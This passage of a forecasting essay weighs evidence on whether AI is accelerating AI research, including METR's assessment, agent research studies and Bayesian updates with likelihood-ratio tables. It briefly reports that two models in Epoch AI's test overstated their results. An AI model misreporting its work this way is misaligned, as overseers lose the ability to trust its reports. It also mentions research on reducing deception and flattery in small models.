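This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate, so an error in either would move several dates at once. The earliest date also comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the project's model, and were used because the others did not match METR's estimate. They may be a good guide if the model underestimated the effect because its assumptions were slightly off, but if the model leaves out something important, these simulations leave it out too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch and reached no firm conclusion. They found that the dates move later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026, because growth from 1.2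 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations that match only the later figure.

A forecast written before METR's assessment avoids some of these problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what would follow if AI let everyone at Anthropic work four times as fast. The article describes this as very unlikely, and its guess is 1.55 times instead. With a fourfold speedup, it estimates that AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast and that the median forecast for AI that automates coding would fall from 4 years away to about 1.3.

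METR's figures imply almost exactly that acceleration, so the condition has been met if METR is right. The size of the update was fixed before anyone knew the result, which protects against choosing it to suit the conclusion, just as listing precedents in advance protects against choosing them for their outcomes. Mowshowitz adds that METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration either, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

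### Tests of agents as researchers

METR measured a company where people and AI work together, so the figures don't show which parts of the work agents can do alone. Four studies from the second half of 2026 tested this more directly, and the results of two seem to conflict with those of the other two.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

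*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published work on. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

The other two studies favour the agents. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn separated choosing experiments from running them. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, models went from matching the best human attempts to the level of Opus 5.5 in less than four months.

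*TasteVal* matters because the main similarity between agents and AutoML is that testing ideas takes a lot of compute. For a company, running experiments 2.3 times as efficiently is equivalent to having 2.3 times as much experimental compute. By Greenblatt's formula, that alone makes research 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45, times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller, because Anthropic's own researchers may choose experiments better than the recruited experts do, and *TasteVal* doesn't measure whether good choices on these tasks carry over to the largest training runs.

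Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes a test in which Claude had more freedom. Claude tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception, flattery and violations of privacy. For each one, it searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, trained models and measured the results on public benchmarks. It found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable, and its best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

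This experiment falls between AutoML and agents on the test that separates them. People chose the problems and benchmarks, as in AutoML, but Claude found its own methods and data instead of choosing from a list. Anthropic also concedes that the success of alignment research is enormously hard to measure, which is why the experiment measured failures.

The four results are more consistent than they first appear. Agents did well when they had to choose informative experiments or improve a score that many known methods could raise. They did badly when they had to invent something as good as a strong new human idea, or satisfy experts on a question that had no agreed score. An automatic score isn't enough to explain the difference, because agents did badly on Epoch AI's task, which also had one. The number of improvements still to be found seems to matter too, as with METR's series on algorithms.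 Few people had tried to reduce those ten failures in those small models, while Epoch AI's target was a method that had already beaten its competitors.

Opus 5.5 is also newer than the two models that Epoch AI tested without knowledge of the method. If efficiency does double every three months, a few months' difference between the models could explain much of the gap.

### Updating the forecast

The illustrative forecast for H, at least a tripling of the pace of AI progress, stood at 28 percent with a low weight for AutoML and at 21 percent with a high one. Suppose that the acceleration METR reports is five times as likely if H is true as if it is false. Then

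28%: odds of 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39, and 0.39 × 5 = 1.94, or 66 percent

21%: odds of 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.27, and 0.27 × 5 = 1.33, or 57 percent

The direct evidence raises both forecasts by more than 35 percentage points, while the choice of AutoML weight now changes the result by nine points. The factor of five is only an example, so other values are worth trying.

| Likelihood ratio of the direct evidence | Starting from 28% | Starting from 21% | Difference in points |
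|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uninformative) | 28% | 21% | 7 |
| 1.5 | 37% | 29% | 8 |
| 2 | 44% | 35% | 9 |
| 5 | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| 10 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| 20 | 89% | 84% | 4 |

AutoML's weight makes slightly more difference after a moderate update than before any update, because multiplying the odds by a given factor changes a probability most when it is near 50 percent. The two forecasters' odds differ by a factor of about 1.5, whatever the direct evidence is. Their disagreement therefore matters as much as the direct evidence only if that evidence also multiplies the odds by about 1.5. If it multiplies them by 20, both forecasters think H very likely and have little reason to keep arguing about AutoML.

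### Why five might be too high

A result can be very surprising without having a high likelihood ratio. The AI Futures Project's figure of under 4 percent means that a 1.7-fold effect was unlikely under its model, but the ratio depends on how much more likely the effect was if H is true than if H is false. Suppose a model gives H a 50 percent chance and a 1.7-fold effect a 4 percent chance. If five-sixths of that 4 percent comes from cases where H is true, the ratio is 5. If it is split evenly, the ratio is 1, and the result shows that the model was wrong without favouring H.

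The forecaster also observes METR's report rather than the acceleration itself, and the report could be mistaken. Suppose that AI would already be having such a large effect by late 2026 with a probability of 0.5 if H is true and 0.05 if it is false. A perfectly reliable report would then have a ratio of 10. Now suppose that METR would report the effect 90 percent of the time if it were real, and a fraction f of the time if it were not:

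P(report if H is true) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × f

P(report if H is false) = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × f

If f is 5 percent, the ratio is 5.1, close to the ratio in the original example. If f is 20 percent, the ratio is 2.3, and the two forecasts become 48 and 38 percent instead of 66 and 57 percent.

The redactions matter to a forecast because they prevent outsiders from finding out how large f is. They give no reason to think that METR is wrong. The published figures suggest that f isn't negligible, since some reasonable analyses of the index show an acceleration of only 1.1. METR's care, its access and its earlier doubts about a large acceleration suggest a smaller f. A ratio between 2 and 5 seems reasonable to me, or higher if a second company's data show the same thing.

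The tests of agents should change the ratio less. The results from Epoch AI and from Kirgis and colleagues are somewhat more likely if H is false, and the results from *TasteVal* and Anthropic's experiment are somewhat more likely if H is true. If the first pair has a combined ratio of 0.6 and the second pair 1.3, together they multiply the odds by 0.78. A ratio of 5 then becomes 3.9, and the forecasts become 60 and 51 percent.

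Much of the other recent news about AI research should not enter the calculation separately. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Both are useful interpretations of METR's evidence, but a forecaster who has already updated on that evidence and then multiplies by a new ratio for each interpretation counts it three times. Cotra also mentions that Anthropic's staff informally report a labour uplift of about 12, close to the 10 that her calculation requires. This is partly new information, but METR reviewed staff surveys too. The AI proofs in mathematics are separate results, but they come from closely related models, so their ratio should be smaller for a forecaster who has already updated on METR's evidence.

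### When the precedents matter again

Some of the other choices that go into the starting forecast matter far more than AutoML's weight. For example, a forecaster could start from 14 percent, Freitas-Groff's figure for potentially transformative inventions, instead of 30 percent. With a low weight for AutoML and a ratio of 5 for the direct evidence, the final forecast would then be 42 percent instead of 66. That is a difference of 24 percentage points, compared with nine for AutoML's weight. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend it on the starting class and the reliability of METR's estimate rather than on AutoML.

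The precedents also matter more when the question extends beyond what METR measured. METR's figures are strong evidence that AI was already speeding up progress in October 2026, but they support a forecast of a 2-fold effect soon more than one of a sustained 3-fold effect several years later. If Greenblatt's formula applies to the pace of progress and compute grows no faster than before, an effect of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of about 2.6, and an effect of 3 requires about 7.4. Agents would therefore have to become nearly three times as helpful as they already are to triple the pace. Both uplifts would be higher under Cotra's stricter calculation, which includes the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

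Whether that happens depends partly on what limits research next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Chip design is the most useful precedent because its tools improved for decades, long enough for new limits to appear. Engineers avoided the design bottleneck predicted in 1997, but verification remained slow and each doubling of chip density took more research effort. A forecaster should therefore expect AI companies to get around some bottlenecks, but should not assume that a faster pace will continue without ever more labour and compute.

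We also don't yet have direct evidence of how many of the agents' discoveries work at the largest scale. Anthropic's automated researchers trained only small models, and the models in Epoch AI's test found too little to answer the question. AutoML is the only precedent with evidence on this, and given the results for Lion and Primer, a forecaster should discount small-scale improvements until a company tests them in large models. Good judgement could reduce this problem, and *TasteVal* is a reason to think that agents are acquiring it.

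Open-ended research is the biggest gap in the evidence. The acceleration METR found is on well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. The index may also become less informative as models approach full marks on its benchmarks. The early attempts to generate programs from brief requests are a more relevant precedent than compilers, because they failed to work out what the user wanted. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had a similar problem. They completed the engineering but did not produce results that the original researchers would accept. If that weakness persists, people will still choose the questions and judge the answers, and by Amdahl's law their share of the work will limit the overall speed-up.

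The record of theorem proving suggests that today's failures may not be permanent, because a new method can remove their cause. Whether Epoch AI's result will last depends on what caused it. If the models failed because they chose poor experiments, the trend in *TasteVal* suggests that newer models may soon succeed. Better experiments will help less if the models chose well but could not think of a sufficiently original method. Epoch AI could distinguish these explanations by repeating the test with a training method that people invented after the newest models finished training, and by having human experts choose the experiments in half of the runs.
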